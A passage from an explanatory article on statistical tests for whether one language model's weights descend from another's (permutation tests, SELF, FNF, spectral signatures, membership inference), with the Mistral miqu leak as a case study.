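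The simplest version of the test measures the distance between the two models, then measures it again after each of 99 random reorderings of one of them. If the original order gives the smallest distance, the p-value is 0.01. Raw distance had placed Amber, an unrelated model, closer to Llama 2 than Llemma, which descends from Llama 2. This test gave a p-value of 0.01 for Llemma and 0.75 for Amber.

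To get smaller p-values without millions of reorderings, the test matches each neuron in one model with the most similar neuron in the other. Neurons in related models tend to match those in the same position, whereas every matching is equally likely if the models are unrelated. With four neurons, a perfect match by position would happen by chance once in 24 cases, and it is far less likely in real layers, which have thousands of neurons. The test measures how closely the matching follows the original order and combines the results from all layers.

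Among 21 models with the same architecture, the test correctly identified all 69 related pairs. For Llama 2 and Llemma, the p-value was too small for the computer to represent, below about 10⁻³⁰⁷, even though Llemma was trained on another 750 billion tokens. Some trace of the neurons' order therefore survives long training, which is encouraging for equivalent-copy watermarks. But this result doesn't show that Alice could read a full identifier, because a correlation of less than 0.1 in each layer would be enough to produce that p-value.

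These p-values are exact if the starting weights follow the same distribution for every neuron and training does not treat neurons differently according to their position. Only one of the two models has to meet these conditions. Alice can make sure hers does, so she doesn't have to trust Bob's account of how he trained his.

### When the suspect has rearranged the weights

Bob can defeat the exact test by shuffling the neurons after training, so Zhu and colleagues designed a second version for models with SwiGLU blocks, where each neuron has a column in W_gate and another in W_up. They run both models on the same texts and match one model's neurons to the other's twice, once by the output of W_gate and once by the output of W_up. Shuffling moves both columns of a neuron together, so the two matchings agree for related models.

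Suppose Alice's neurons are in the order A, B, C and Bob's are in the order C, A, B. Both matchings pair his first neuron with her C, his second with A and his third with B, so they agree even though the positions have changed. For an unrelated model, two matchings of three neurons would agree by chance about one time in six.

This version compares neurons' activity while the models run, so rewritings elsewhere in the model don't affect it either. For instance, reordering the shared coordinates or scaling the normalization gains leaves that activity the same apart from rounding. The team also replaced individual feed-forward blocks with new ones twice as wide, trained from scratch to imitate the old blocks. The test still detected the relationship in every replaced block.

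This version doesn't give an exact p-value, because no theorem guarantees how its result behaves for unrelated models. The evidence that it behaves like a p-value is empirical. Over 141 unrelated pairs, the results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be. Zhu and colleagues also compared two models trained on the same data from different starting weights, and the results at four stages of training were 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03. A value as low as 0.03 would turn up in about one in ten sets of four independent tests, so it isn't a clear failure.

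The team's methods can't show whether one model descends from another or both descend from a common ancestor. They also classify a distilled student as independent of its teacher, because the student starts from its own random weights.

### Newer tests of lineage

SELF computes a model's fingerprint from only the query and key weights, so it needs no chosen inputs. It computes the singular values of W_QW_Kᵀ, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. Reordering the shared coordinates doesn't change these values. It also computes the eigenvalues of W_QᵀW_K, which stay the same if someone inserts an invertible matrix between queries and keys. The fingerprint consists of the 256 largest values of each kind from each of the first eight layers.

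On a benchmark of 65 models, SELF classified 99.6 percent of cases correctly, compared with 98.3 percent for HuRef and 89.4 percent for REEF. Zhang, Xu and Zheng chose their threshold partly because it gave the best result on this benchmark, so the comparison slightly favors SELF. Nearby thresholds also gave more than 99 percent, however. SELF did better on models with a lot of additional training. HuRef's similarity between Llama 2 and Llemma was only 0.23, not far above the 0.18 that Zeng and colleagues found for two independently trained models.

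*SELF* doesn't test uneven scaling of the normalization gains. This scaling changes both matrices, so the examiner should first multiply the gains back into the weights.

Two tests from 2026 use other properties. One, *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), borrows a method from brain imaging. It runs two models on the same ten texts and finds, in each model, 64 groups of coordinates that tend to be active together. The score is the highest correlation between the token-by-token activity of any group in one model and any group in the other. Three models with reordered weights each scored at least 0.997 against their originals, and scores stayed above 0.98 when the weights were also scaled.

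The table compares results for Llama 2 or its chat version with Llemma and with an unrelated model.

| Test | Llemma | Unrelated model | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, exact version | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | 0.36 (Amber) | P-value |
| SELF | 12.7 | 34.5 (Mistral 7B) | Distance; below 24 counts as related |
| FNF | 0.83 | 0.30 (Amber) | Correlation; above 0.5 counts as strong |

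FNF is harder to use as evidence because its score isn't a p-value and doesn't depend only on copied weights. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, two models of different sizes from the same developer, scored 0.54, while Mistral 7B and Solar 10.7B, which was built from Mistral's weights, scored 0.57. A score in that range could mean that someone copied the weights, or only that the two models had similar training.

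Zhang, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, describe each weight matrix W by a single number. They compute the eigenvalues of WᵀW and measure how quickly the largest ones fall off. If λ is the eigenvalue just below the k largest, the number is

1 + k / Σ ln(λ_i/λ),

where the sum runs over those k eigenvalues. For eigenvalues of 8, 4, 2 and 1, with k = 2, this is 1 + 2/(ln 4 + ln 2), or about 1.96. Multiplying every weight by the same factor leaves the ratios unchanged, and so do reordering and rotation. A standard transformer has seven large matrices per layer, so 224 numbers describe a 32-layer model.

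This makes it practical to compare large collections, and the study covered up to 499 models. Llama 3.1 and Tulu 3, which was trained from it, had almost identical values of about 2.85, while Llama 2's value was clearly different. The proof of invariance doesn't cover uneven scaling or a general invertible matrix between values and outputs, so an attacker could use either to change the signature.

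FNF needs access to the suspect model's internal activity, and the other tests need its weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers a test for a model behind an interface. Models tend to retain examples from late in training better than earlier ones, so if Alice shuffled her training data at random and recorded the order, she can test whether the suspect assigns higher probabilities to the later examples. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models. This test requires no inserted mark, but an outside examiner would need to see Alice's training examples and their order.

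None of these tests can identify the leaker, because all of Alice's equivalent copies have the same parent.

### The Mistral leak

The leak of Mistral's "miqu" model shows how lineage and tracing differ. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote in his statement about the watermarked copy that the company had retrained the model from Llama 2. TechBriefly (2024) dates the statement to January 31, 2024, and The Decoder reported the same origin for the model. Neither report establishes that the watermark led Mistral to the customer, so the case shows only that a marked copy leaked.

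Zhu and colleagues later confirmed part of this account from the weights. Their exact test gave a p-value below about 10⁻³⁰⁷ for miqu and Llama 2 70B, compared with 0.57 for Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. But anyone could have fine-tuned Llama 2, so this result doesn't prove that the file came from Mistral. To prove that, an examiner would have to compare the file with Mistral's private weights.

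The exact test fails if someone has shuffled the shared coordinates or the neurons in every layer. It easily identified miqu, so Mistral's watermark can't have been a random reordering of either kind. The watermark could still have been a reordering of attention heads, a small change to the weights or a trained response.
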